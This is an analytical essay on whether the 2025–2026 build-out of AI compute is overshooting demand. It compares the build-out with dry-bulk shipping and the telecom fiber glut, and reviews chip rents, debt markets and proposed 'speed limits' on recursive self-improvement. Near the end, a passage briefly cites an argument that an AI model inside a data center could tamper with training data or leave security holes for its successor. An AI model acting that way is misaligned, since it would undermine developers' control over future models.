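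Recent orders fit this pattern. In the first half of 2024, orders for new dry-bulk ships fell by 34% from a year earlier, although the market was good, according to Maritime Professional's *Dry Bulk Newbuild Contracting Falls 34%* (2024). Sales of used ships rose by 12% in the same period, even though their prices had risen more than those of new ones. Yards were full of orders for other kinds of ship, while used ships were available immediately. By April 2025, the average wait for a new dry-bulk ship had passed two and a half years. IFCHOR GALBRAITHS's *Average lead time for new bulk carrier orders have risen* (2025) lists this wait as a deterrent to buyers, along with high prices and doubts about which fuel future ships will burn, so the wait may not have been the main deterrent.

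Kalouptsidi's finding seems to contradict the order rule in the previous section, in which a longer build lag always makes overshoot worse, but buyers decide differently in the two cases. The company in that rule responds to today's shortfall however long delivery takes, while Kalouptsidi's shipowners consider what a ship will earn after delivery. Both can also be right, because a longer wait may reduce orders during a boom and still leave more of those orders arriving after it ends.

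The damping effect is probably weaker for AI because AI companies expect their needs to keep growing, while shipowners mostly worry that a surge will pass. A longer wait therefore leads AI companies to order more, since each order has to cover more years of growth.

### How American carriers misjudged Internet traffic

In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid fiber-optic cable across the United States to carry rapidly growing Internet traffic. A 1998 US Department of Commerce report said this traffic was doubling every 100 days, and officials repeated the figure in many speeches. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) traces the figure to a telephone interview with someone at JD Power, a market-research firm.

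The Commerce Department's claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days implied 12.5-fold growth a year. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* puts the actual rate at about twofold. A carrier that believed the department would have expected traffic to grow 158-fold in two years, when it grew about fourfold.

The claim had some basis. In a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) wrote that two executives of UUNet, a large Internet carrier, had mostly been talking about capacity, not traffic, and only about their own network. According to CAIDA's *what happened instead of measurement*, traffic may have doubled every 90 days for a few months in 1995 and 1996. But six years of growth at that rate would have meant a 16-million-fold increase, more than the users and modems of the time could have generated. Providers would not release their data, so the true figures took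 five years to come out, and carriers learned about their own market later than they would have learned about a rival's construction site.

Some forecasters also mistakenly applied the Internet's growth rate to all long-distance traffic. At the end of 1997, the Internet used only about 10% of the bandwidth on American long-distance networks. Private data lines used 45% and were growing by 40% a year, while voice calls used the other 45% and were growing by 10%. At those rates, total demand would quadruple in four years, which is about what happened.

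The length of long-distance fiber grew about fivefold in the same four years. If the equipment had stayed the same, capacity would have outgrown demand by only about a quarter. But new equipment could send many wavelengths of light through one fiber, which multiplied what each fiber could carry by about 100. Potential capacity therefore grew roughly 500-fold, though carriers could use the extra capacity only after paying for the new equipment. Carriers had misjudged technical progress as badly as demand.

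### Idle fiber, falling prices and bankruptcies

Estimates of the glut depended on what people counted. *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* (Deseret News, June 2001) reported that only 5% of the fiber was in use. Merrill Lynch put worldwide use at under 9%. But in *Is glut killing fiber optic firms?*, some analysts told Deseret News that such figures included spare fiber laid to avoid digging up the streets again. Fiber is a small part of the cost of a network, so a carrier that opens a trench has good reason to put in more than it needs.

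A better measure is how much of the equipped network carried traffic. Laser Focus World gives an estimate of 5% to 15% of the Internet backbone's fully provisioned capacity, which is still a large surplus. Traffic would take about three to four years to fill the network if it doubled every year, or four to six and a half years if it doubled every 18 months.

Prices fell much faster than traffic rose. A high-speed link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, according to figures from the research firm TeleGeography published by the Richmond Fed. The price dropped by about two-thirds each year, so a carrier would have needed three times as much traffic every year to keep its revenue steady. If its traffic only doubled, its revenue would fall by a third. Lightwave's *Bandwidth price collapse* reports that many carriers had planned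 for double-digit annual price cuts, but some wholesale prices ended up 99% lower than when the carriers built their networks two or three years before.

Spending on telecom equipment grew by 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, then fell by 24% in 2001, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). That returned spending to roughly its 1998 or 1999 level, while traffic kept growing. Equipment makers were hit hard, like the players far up the supply chain in the beer game. An index of their shares fell by 86% between March 2000 and September 2001, the Dallas Fed found, and Corning, the largest maker of fiber, laid off 12,000 people.

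Many of the builders failed. NYU Stern's *Letter from the Dean* lists Exodus, Global Crossing, 360networks and Winstar among the bankrupt companies, and puts total spending on 90 million miles of fiber at about $30 billion. Global Crossing had debts of $12.4 billion and had once had a market value of about $50 billion, according to Caslon.

### Separating the causes

Wrong forecasts explain most of the telecom surplus. The expected increase was 158-fold and the actual increase was fourfold, a far bigger error than any in the shipping example. Construction time let the error grow, but even a network built in six months would have been several times too large if it were sized to that forecast. The delay in traffic data mattered more, because timely data could have exposed the mistake in 1997 or 1998.

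Rivalry made the surplus larger. siliconindia's *And God Said* reports that about a dozen carriers built 41 cross-country networks within a few years. If several of them had planned on a leading market share, they would have overbuilt even with a correct forecast of demand.

Carriers raised much of the money to build by selling high-yield bonds, which let companies with little revenue act on the same forecast as established ones. This debt also explains why carriers so often went bankrupt, since a carrier that owes interest can't wait four years for traffic to arrive. But lenders presumably believed the forecast too, so easy credit and bad forecasts were not independent causes. The Richmond Fed also quotes a 2002 speech that blamed regulators for leading investors to think the government would protect weak competitors.

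The network stayed in use after many of its owners failed. Odlyzko wrote in *Internet economics, Internet evolution, and misleading networking myths* (2005) that the industry still suffered from "gross overinvestment", but he expected traffic to keep growing strongly. Wang and Chen observe in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) that Internet infrastructure eventually became central to the economy, even though many Internet companies of the late 1990s were never worth what investors had paid. Investors can lose heavily on surplus capacity that is still useful to later buyers, if it lasts long enough.

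### AI chips and buildings compared

AI companies buy two very different kinds of asset, and neither matches ships or fiber exactly.

| | Dry-bulk ships | Telecom fiber | AI chips | AI buildings and power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful life | About 25 years | Decades, but much less for the electronics | A few years | Decades |
| Resale | Active market; ships can go where the cargo is | Fixed in place; bankrupt carriers sold cheaply | Movable and easy to rent out, but newer chips lower their value | Fixed in place; valuable while power is scarce |
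| Builders | Many owners | A dozen or so national carriers, plus local ones | A few very large buyers and many small ones | Large cloud companies and specialist developers |
| Visibility of orders | Brokers track the order book | Routes visible; traffic and usable capacity largely hidden | Suppliers publish total sales; most individual orders are private | Visible by satellite once work starts |

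The short life of chips makes a glut shorter but more costly. Suppose an industry has twice the capacity it needs and stops ordering, while demand grows by 20% a year. Demand catches up after 1.7 years if the assets are chips that lose a fifth of their usefulness every year, and after 3.1 years if they are ships or fiber that lose 4% a year.

The chips' owners nevertheless lose more. A chip does 32% of its lifetime work in those 1.7 years, whereas a ship or fiber does 12% in 3.1 years. If rents halve during the glut, the chip's owner loses 16% of the chip's lifetime income and the ship's owner loses 6% of the ship's. Early income is worth more than late income, so discounting at 8% a year narrows the difference, to losses of 20% and 16% of the asset's value. But the ship's owner, or whoever buys the ship if the owner goes bankrupt, also has two more decades to profit from a recovery.

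These rates of aging are invented, and Wang and Chen list uncertainty about useful lives among the risks that data-center developers face. A surplus will last longer and cost its owners less if AI companies keep finding uses for old chips, but it will be shorter and cost them more if new chips make old ones uneconomic sooner.

Orders for short-lived assets such as chips also fall by a smaller percentage when growth stops. An industry with 100 units that grows by 20 units a year has to order 24 a year if it retires 4% of its units annually, and 40 if it retires 20%. When growth stops, orders fall to 4 in the first case and 20 in the second. Suppliers of the long-lived asset lose 83% of their sales, and chip suppliers lose half. This protection disappears if customers already have a surplus, since they can then stop replacing old chips too.

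Data-center buildings are closer to fiber. Fiber carriers could leave much of their spare capacity without electronics and lose little by it, and the owner of a building with power but no servers can similarly wait to equip it until demand arrives. But an AI company that has already filled its buildings with chips has put about two-thirds of its money into equipment that loses value even when idle.

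## Whether AI compute has overshot so far

If delays had led companies to order too much compute, the signs would appear in roughly this order. Companies would raise their orders after news of a rival's progress. The new capacity would open after growth in demand had slowed, so some chips would sit idle, rents would fall, and companies would then cancel orders. By early December 2026, spending and most measures of use were still growing fast, but rents for some of the newest chips had dropped sharply within weeks. Builders had also delayed or dropped many data-center projects, though the recorded reasons are mainly local opposition, lack of power and expensive debt, not a lack of customers.

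### Spending plans after DeepSeek

According to Fitzgerald, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. That puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. In January 2026 the four companies expected to spend at least $640 billion that year, and by October they expected $720–740 billion. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

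Some of this increase in spending reflects higher prices, so spending has grown faster than the capacity it buys. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and that memory now makes up 40–50% of the component cost of an AI chip.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek provided a natural test of whether these companies order more after news of a competitor. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that performed almost as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, at about $5.6 million. Investors concluded that developers might need far fewer chips, and on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value.

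Nvidia's biggest customers did not cut their spending plans. On 4 February Alphabet, Google's parent company, said it would spend about $75 billion in 2025, up from about $53 billion in 2024. Two days later Amazon indicated that it would spend about $100 billion, up from $83 billion.

This may not have been racing, because the news gave companies two opposite reasons to change their plans. A rival was closer than they had thought, which raises effort in Richardson's model. A good AI model also seemed to need less compute, which should lower effort. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, suggested that cheaper AI would increase total demand for compute. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which people sometimes use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently.

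The timing also weakens the case that the companies were racing. On 3 January, before R1 came out, Microsoft announced its plan to spend $80 billion in its financial year. Meta announced its plan to spend $60–65 billion on 24 January, before share prices fell. Alphabet and Amazon usually give their forecasts in early February anyway.

The absence of cuts is more informative. Companies could not easily stop construction already under way, but they often buy servers, the larger part of the cost, only months ahead. If the big buyers had believed that R1 made most of their planned chips unnecessary, they could have ordered fewer within the year. They therefore did not share the investors' first reaction, but we cannot tell from this episode how much of their spending, if any, was a response to DeepSeek.

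A similar test came in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the American frontier. Between July and October, the four companies' combined forecast for the year barely changed, from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion. Only Microsoft reduced its forecast, because suppliers were late. The companies issued their July forecasts at about the time of K3's release, so those forecasts could already include a response. But neither Chinese model was followed by a jump in orders large enough to distinguish from the other influences on these budgets.

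### Whether demand has slowed

Capacity that opens after demand has slowed would be better evidence of overshoot, but demand was clearly growing up to the middle of 2026. *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal figures of $16.3 billion for Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, up from $1.1 billion a year earlier.

Tokens are the pieces of text, images or other data that a model reads and writes. Google reported that its services processed 480 trillion tokens a month in spring 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, almost a sevenfold increase in a year. Matsuoka calculates that growth over the last seven months of that period was equivalent to 4.7-fold a year.

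Matsuoka thinks token counts exaggerate demand. Google adds AI summaries to search results whether or not users ask for them. Some providers, particularly in China, sell tokens below cost. Agents reread the same material many times, and customers who want to save money can cut this rereading first. Companies also tend to publish token counts when they are impressive. After allowing for these biases, Matsuoka puts underlying growth at two- to threefold a year.

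Whether that is enough depends on efficiency as well as on construction. Matsuoka measures capacity by how fast chips can move data from memory, which usually limits how quickly they can produce text. Under announced plans, this capacity grows about 2.6-fold by 2029. The data moved per token falls by about 30% a year as models and software improve. If token use grows by a factor of g each year, the share of capacity in use after three years is

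(0.7g)³ / 2.6

If demand grows 1.5-fold a year, customers would use only 45% of the capacity. If it doubles each year, demand would slightly exceed capacity. The growth needed to use all the capacity falls to about 1.6-fold a year if efficiency improves by only 15% a year, and rises to about 2.4-fold if efficiency improves by 45%.

On these figures, underlying growth of two- to threefold is at or above the threshold, but it has to continue for years. Writing in July 2026, Matsuoka saw signs that it might not, though only a few weeks of data were available. In a survey he cites, about 60% of businesses said they were limiting their AI spending, and many had begun using fewer tokens per task.

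Chip rental prices suggest that demand stayed strong for at least another three months. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reports that Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its hourly rates for four types of Nvidia chip by 17–21% from 1 October. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a machine-written summary of Nvidia's November earnings call, reports that customers were renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, at twice the original price. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the cost of a token had fallen by almost 60% since May, which had increased use and left cloud companies with no spare capacity. Nvidia benefits from reporting strong demand, but Nebius would have risked losing customers by raising its rates if the market had plenty of idle chips.

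### The fall in rents

Rents for a given chip normally fall as newer ones appear. An H100 rented for about $8 an hour in 2023, when few were available, and between $2 and $3 by late 2024, while the large companies kept raising their spending. A falling rent alone therefore doesn't establish a glut. The drop in November 2026 is more striking because it was fast, affected Nvidia's newest generation (Blackwell), and came after even old chips had become more expensive.

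The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". According to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which relays that report, multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30–40% within weeks. Parekh's *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026) collects other figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis and from Ornn, which tracks completed rentals. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports a different series.

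| What the figure covers | Change | Period | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year contracts for some advanced Nvidia chips | Down 30–40% | A few weeks to late November | The Information |
| Small Blackwell clusters at SpaceX | Down 20–35% | Late November | SemiAnalysis |
| Large clusters for training models | Rising | Late November | Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive |
| B300 | Down 24% | From mid-October | Ornn |
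| H200 | Down 16% | From early November | Ornn |
| B200 | Down 9% | From early November | Ornn |
| B200 and B300, implied rents | Up 4.7% and down 5.7% | Week to 28 November | EconoTimes |

These measures disagree on both direction and level. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in completed deals but $3.53 in a sample of advertised prices. Parekh quotes a market rate of $6.53 for the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. Following one series over time is safer than comparing two.

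SpaceX cut small customers' rents from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what Anthropic and Google were already paying. This removed a premium that small customers had paid because chips were scarce. B200 rents were still 48% higher than in late August, despite the recent fall. If that figure and Ornn's come from the same series, rents rose from an index value of 100 in August to about 162 in early November, then fell to 148.

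The fall in multi-year rents is more worrying for owners, because these prices depend on what both sides expect chips to earn later. Suppose a three-year contract is priced at the average hourly rent expected over its term, and everyone used to expect a steady 100. If today's rent is 91 and the contract price has fallen to 65, renters expect the hourly rent to fall to about 39 by the end of the third year, assuming a steady decline. This is only an illustration, because the real figures behind the 91 and the 65 may cover different chips. But contract prices could already reflect a surplus that hasn't arrived yet.

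Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI, reported a smaller change. He signed three-to-five-year contracts for B200s and B300s at 20% below October's average price, according to 财联社.

Some of the extra supply did not come from build lags. A new American export rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers, so sellers had more chips to offer in the United States. The law firm Morrison Foerster dates the rule to 19 November, but B300 rents had been falling since mid-October, so the rule can't fully explain the decline unless sellers acted well before it took effect. 财联社 also mentions higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers, which made AI companies less eager to take more Nvidia chips.

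### Idle chips and unsold servers

Companies rarely publish how much of the time their chips are busy, so the evidence of idle capacity comes from individual cases. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that, according to brokers, some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed. These startups had apparently committed to more servers than they could use, which fits the definition of overshoot on a small scale.

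Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX then offered to other tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. Anthropic seems to be upgrading its hardware rather than cutting back. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so the cluster has about 6% of the computing power of Amazon's New Carlisle site, and Anthropic had far more capacity on order. SpaceX still has to find a tenant, just as large numbers of newer chips arrive. Parekh notes that JPMorgan estimated in June that suppliers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025.

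Servers can go unsold because data centers are late, even when compute is scarce. A company with nowhere to put its servers may try to postpone delivery or resell them while its customers wait for capacity. Servers would then become cheaper to buy, but chips already installed and powered would stay expensive to rent. Rents for installed chips also fell in November, so building delays alone don't explain what happened.

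Matsuoka sees it as a warning that Meta and SpaceX's xAI began renting out their capacity at all, because companies with such large AI programs presumably know how much they can use. But a company may also rent out its chips because a tenant such as Anthropic will pay more than it could earn by using them itself.

### Cancelled projects

Builders cancelled many projects before rents fell, whereas in an overshoot rents would fall first. MacCarthy cites an estimate by the news site Heatmap that cancellations in 2026 came to $260 billion, which Heatmap ties to local opposition. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that at least 47 large American projects had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked by October. That count comes from the data firm RegLayer, which considers it conservative. Also in October, analysts at Bernstein judged only about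 35% of the planned American pipeline credible.

Some of the lost projects were duplicate requests. Developers sometimes ask several utilities to power the same data center, hoping that one will agree. When utilities tightened their rules, they removed many of these "phantom" requests from their queues, which lowered the planned total without reducing real capacity.

Power also affects individual projects. The Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out of a planned data center in Loughton, England, where the grid may not deliver electricity until the 2030s. The developer, Nscale, said its relationship with Microsoft had not changed.

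The largest buyers' commitments kept growing. At the end of September Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, according to Fitzgerald, and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun.

### Tighter debt markets

Lenders became more cautious in October. CoreWeave is one of the largest neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI computing. It had issued bonds in June at 9.625% interest. On 14 October, investors sold these bonds so heavily that the yield, the return a new buyer would earn, passed 15%. CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5% the same day (Phillips and Peck, 2026, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*).

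CoreWeave's interest-bearing debt grew from $21.6 billion to $35.6 billion in the first half of the year. It planned capital spending of $35–39 billion in 2026 and expected revenue of at most $13.2 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *CoreWeave，撕开了AI算力债务狂欢的第一道裂缝* (2026). The New York Times, cited by Parekh, reports that CoreWeave leases its data centers for at least 15 years, while its customers commit for less time. CoreWeave must therefore keep paying its landlords even if customers leave or the rents it charges fall.

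Concerns about AI were only part of the reason for the sell-off. American inflation came in higher than expected that morning, and the yield on ten-year government bonds briefly passed 5.3%. Phillips and Peck found it hard to identify the immediate cause. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes act irrationally.

Other companies had trouble raising money too. Parekh's newsletter reports that worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Monthly totals depend heavily on a few large deals, so these figures make the decline in lending look steadier than it was. SB Energy, which is building data centers mainly for OpenAI, put its stock-market listing on hold. According to the Financial Times, it needed $174 billion and had not yet completed a data center.

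The four largest spenders rely less on lenders, but their combined free cash flow (the cash left from operations after capital spending) fell to $62 billion over the last four quarters, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they brought in during the third quarter. If the four raise their spending to $1 trillion in 2027, they will have to borrow or draw on savings unless their operations bring in over $200 billion more than they do now.

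Lenders are part of what Richardson called restraint, but here they acted late, because companies had already signed the year's leases by mid-October. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give a headline total of $1.3 trillion, but count slightly under $1 trillion as binding. Expensive debt can stop the next round of projects more easily than it can cancel leases already signed.

### Forecasts of a shortage and of a glut

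Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues based their forecast of 50 GW of new data-center capacity in 2027 partly on satellite images. The images show 40 campuses at an advanced stage of construction, most of them over halfway finished, that are due to add more than 24 GW that year. Hundreds of other sites are also well advanced. If this reading of the images is right, those 40 campuses alone would supply nearly all of the investor Brad Gerstner's guess of about 25 GW. SemiAnalysis sells its data-center forecasts, but anyone with similar images can check this part of the argument.

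They do not expect a surplus to follow, because memory and processor chips may become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. Buildings could then stand partly empty while chip rents stay high. Five weeks later, SemiAnalysis told clients it was seeing "signs of a broader pricing cooldown" for Nvidia's chips. A temporary dip could still be followed by a chip shortage in 2027, but it makes the shortage look less certain.

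MacCarthy agrees that there is a shortage today but expects it to turn into a glut, as happened with railroads and Internet networks. The supply figures MacCarthy quotes are close to those of SemiAnalysis. Morgan Stanley expected 51 GW of new facilities in 2027 and 68 GW in 2028, against demand for 56 GW and 86 GW. The shortage would disappear if demand over the two years were 119 GW instead of 142 GW, or 16% lower than forecast, a small error in a market growing this fast. If Morgan Stanley is right, however, the glut can't begin before 2029.

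The research firm Gartner has estimated whether the investment will be profitable, which is separate from whether the capacity will be used. *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter, 2026) reports Gartner's calculation that data-center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced spending, financing costs and a normal return. Gartner forecasts at most $3.6 trillion, or 42% of that. Despite the article's title, the shortfall is between the revenue owners need and the revenue Gartner expects.

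The gap could be smaller than it looks. A building that opens in 2029 can earn money for decades, so a calculation that ends in 2030 may include most of its cost and little of its income. Companies also use compute for research and for improving products such as advertising, and that benefit may not be counted as AI revenue. Still, if Gartner is even roughly right, many owners would have built less had they known what they would earn, which would be an overshoot even if all their chips were in use.

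The three forecasts can therefore all come true. Data centers could remain full through 2028, too many could open after that, and owners could lose money throughout. Gartner expects the losses to fall mainly on neoclouds and thinks more than 80% of them will stop operating independently.

### Competing explanations for the boom

Racing is only one possible reason for the spending. Customer demand, easy credit and physical bottlenecks could each produce much of what has been observed, and each leads to a different prediction about what happens next.

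| Main cause | What one would expect to see | Evidence up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Developers commit to more compute after a strong rival release, even if their own sales and chip rents have not changed | No clear jump after DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K3 |
| Customer demand | Orders follow sales, and chips stay busy without subsidies | Sales, use and rents rose together until the autumn |
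| Easy credit | Borrowers cut back when interest rates rise, while companies with their own cash carry on | Neoclouds struggled in October; the four largest companies kept or raised most of their plans |
| Physical bottlenecks | Companies spend less than planned, and rents fall when new capacity opens | Late deliveries at Microsoft; high rents until October |

Customer demand fits the figures to mid-2026 best, but it is hard to separate from racing. When Anthropic rents chips to train a better model than OpenAI's, it pushes up rents, and its suppliers record it as a customer. Wang and Chen are also concerned about circular demand, in which a company builds capacity for customers who can pay only as long as investors keep funding them. They also mention double ordering, in which customers who fear a shortage may order the same chips from several suppliers.

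A breakdown of rented compute by use would help show whether racing or customer demand is the main cause of its growth. If racing is the main cause, developers should be adding research compute faster than their sales justify, and should add more when a rival pulls ahead. If customer demand is the main cause, most new capacity should go to paid work, and a developer with slow sales should order less whatever its rivals do.

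Easy credit can explain the neoclouds' growth better than it can explain the large companies' spending. When interest rates rose in the autumn, Amazon kept its spending forecast at $220 billion and said it expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Credit may still matter to Amazon indirectly, because some of its customers depend on borrowed or invested money.

The next few quarters will provide better evidence, because rents have now fallen. Companies that build for customers should order less as rents fall, while companies that are racing may treat cheap chips as a chance to get ahead. Under the bottleneck explanation, rents should drop where new capacity opens and stay high elsewhere. In an overshoot, installed and powered chips would sit unused, starting with older chips, and large buyers would give up capacity without replacing it. In early November, *AI investment doubts rise, but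 chip demand keeps surging* (Chen, 2026) still described rising chip demand alongside worries about delayed spending.

### How construction delays affect a glut

A late data center can prevent a glut or postpone it, depending on what companies order in the meantime. Suppose an industry has 100 units of capacity at the end of 2026, all in use, and has ordered another 100 for 2027. Demand grows by 60% a year, to 160 units at the end of 2027 and 256 at the end of 2028. If the new capacity opens on time, the industry has 200 units at the end of 2027, 25% more than it needs.

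Now suppose that half of the new capacity opens a year late. The industry has 150 units at the end of 2027, and customers who want 160 complain of a shortage. What follows depends on whether companies count the 50 late units:

- If they do, they order 56 more for 2028 and end that year with the 256 that customers want.
- If they don't, they order 106 to make up the whole difference. The late units arrive as well, and the industry has 306, or 20% too many.

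The delay prevents the glut in the first case and postpones it by a year in the second. Observers can easily mistake one case for the other in 2027, because both begin with the same shortage. The published project pipeline is little help in telling them apart if analysts can't agree which projects are real.

Delays can also stop projects. If rents fall while a site is waiting for power, the investor can cancel the project before buying the servers. Many of the projects that opponents and utilities blocked in 2026 would have opened in 2028 or later, so blocking them reduces supply in the years when MacCarthy's argument implies a glut.

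On the other hand, a long shortage encourages customers to use less. High prices give businesses more reason to switch to smaller models, trim what their agents read or run open models on their own machines. Meta expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If all of that gain came from using fewer chips per task, Meta would have to run more than ten times as many tasks to keep the same chips busy. A delayed site may therefore open after the demand that justified it has moved elsewhere.

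Which owners would lose most depends on model prices. Matsuoka calculates that if cheap open models lower the price of the best closed ones, the worst investments will be chips bought for 2028 and 2029, but that if the best models stay expensive, companies that bought in 2026, when memory prices peaked, will be worst off. Companies were making final decisions on the 2028 and 2029 sites in mid-2026, several months before rents began to fall.

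## The three lags combined, and what would lengthen or shorten them

A developer can respond to a rival's progress by moving staff and existing chips to a new project or by ordering more compute. In both cases, it must first learn of the rival's progress. If it orders compute, it must also wait for construction, which makes the compute loop more than ten times as long as the release loop.

### Adding up the delays

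Anthropic's public models trailed its best internal ones by roughly nine weeks in 2026. About four of those weeks came from the interval between releases, since the newest Opus model was 29 days old on average, and about five came from holding models back. OpenAI declared its code red two weeks after Gemini 3 was released. Data-center budgets change more slowly, and three months is a reasonable guess for companies that revise their plans every quarter. Building a data center takes about two years at a well-prepared site.

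| Part of the delay, in weeks | Release loop | Compute loop |
|---|---|---|
| Half the release interval | 4 | 4 |
| Holding models back before release | 5 | 5 |
| Deciding how to respond | 2 | 13 |
| Construction | 0 | 104 |
| Total | 11 | 126 |
| Total if rivals disclosed new capability at once | 2 | 117 |

Immediate disclosure would shorten the release loop by 82%, because most of that loop's delay comes from late information. It would shorten the compute loop by only 7%, or 4% if construction took four years, because construction takes up most of that loop.

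A lag of eleven weeks is too short to make the lead alternate in the worked case with prompt restraint, where the threshold is about five months. The compute loop's lag of 126 weeks is well past that threshold, but whether its swings fade depends on whether companies count their own orders. If A and B each count everything they have ordered, and respond to the results the other gets from the capacity it is running, nearly all of the 126 weeks delays only their reaction to each other, and the swings in the lead fade. The three months of deciding may also delay restraint, but the swings still fade when that delay is less than about ten months. If each company ignores the capacity it has ordered but is not yet running, its restraint comes two years late and the swings grow.

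News of a rival's orders would shorten the compute loop far more than news of its models. If B learned of A's order within weeks, it could respond two years before A's site opened.

### A wait before a model helps build the next

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that developers should slow their capability gains so that safety work could keep up, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed a federal law with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. A company would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

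Anthropic adopted a 14-day version, which it called an experiment and said may get longer. It also postponed its next generation's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the gap between 14 days and 60 is a sign of the pressure on companies to satisfy investors while working on safety.

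A waiting period does not delay a developer's reaction to its rivals. It delays the benefit that the developer gets from its own last success. Suppose that research speed, c, grows in proportion to the ability of the models that researchers were allowed to use w years ago:

c' = r·c(t−w)

The growth rate λ then solves λ = r·e^(−λw). If research speed would double every six months without a wait, a 60-day wait lengthens the doubling time to 7.2 months. If it would double every month, the same wait lengthens the doubling time to two months. A fixed wait therefore slows fast growth much more than slow growth but does not stop either, just as late information slows a runaway race without ending it.

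More detailed forecasts come from the takeoff model of the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI scenarios. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports the group's median estimates. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to forecast superintelligence, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

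| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | | | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | |

The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. All the delays are far shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. Lifland's estimates also assume the wait applies to every small improvement. A law that covered only "significantly" better models would give companies a reason to improve in steps small enough to stay below the threshold.

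*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week postponement "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both can be right, because in six weeks Anthropic may lose much of its lead over a rival that doesn't slow down, while research on training methods continues and the postponed model starts from better methods. The postponement lengthens one release interval and probably makes the next step larger.

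Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse. If its internal models keep improving, each week of the pause adds a week to the gap between its internal and released models.

### Releasing the model during the wait

Patel proposes letting a company use a model to build its successor only after the public has used the model for at least 90 days. This would add the same kind of delay to self-improvement and shorten the information lag. A company in a hurry would have a strong reason to release early, because each week it kept a model secret would delay its own research by a week.

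The rule would also give companies less reason to cheat on a pacing agreement, since a company that followed the rule could not use a secret model to build the next one.

One objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a company that can't trust its safeguards when the public uses a model should trust them even less inside the data center that trains the next one, where the AI could tamper with training data or leave security holes for its successor. This argument is persuasive about loss of control but weaker about misuse, because a model that might help a stranger build a biological weapon does not pose that danger among a few hundred vetted researchers.

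Public release also helps followers. For 90 days a foreign company could use the model in its own research while the developer could not. Patel suggests that public models might refuse to do frontier AI research. This would block the most direct way for followers to benefit, but they could still distill the models' other outputs.

### Limits on capability

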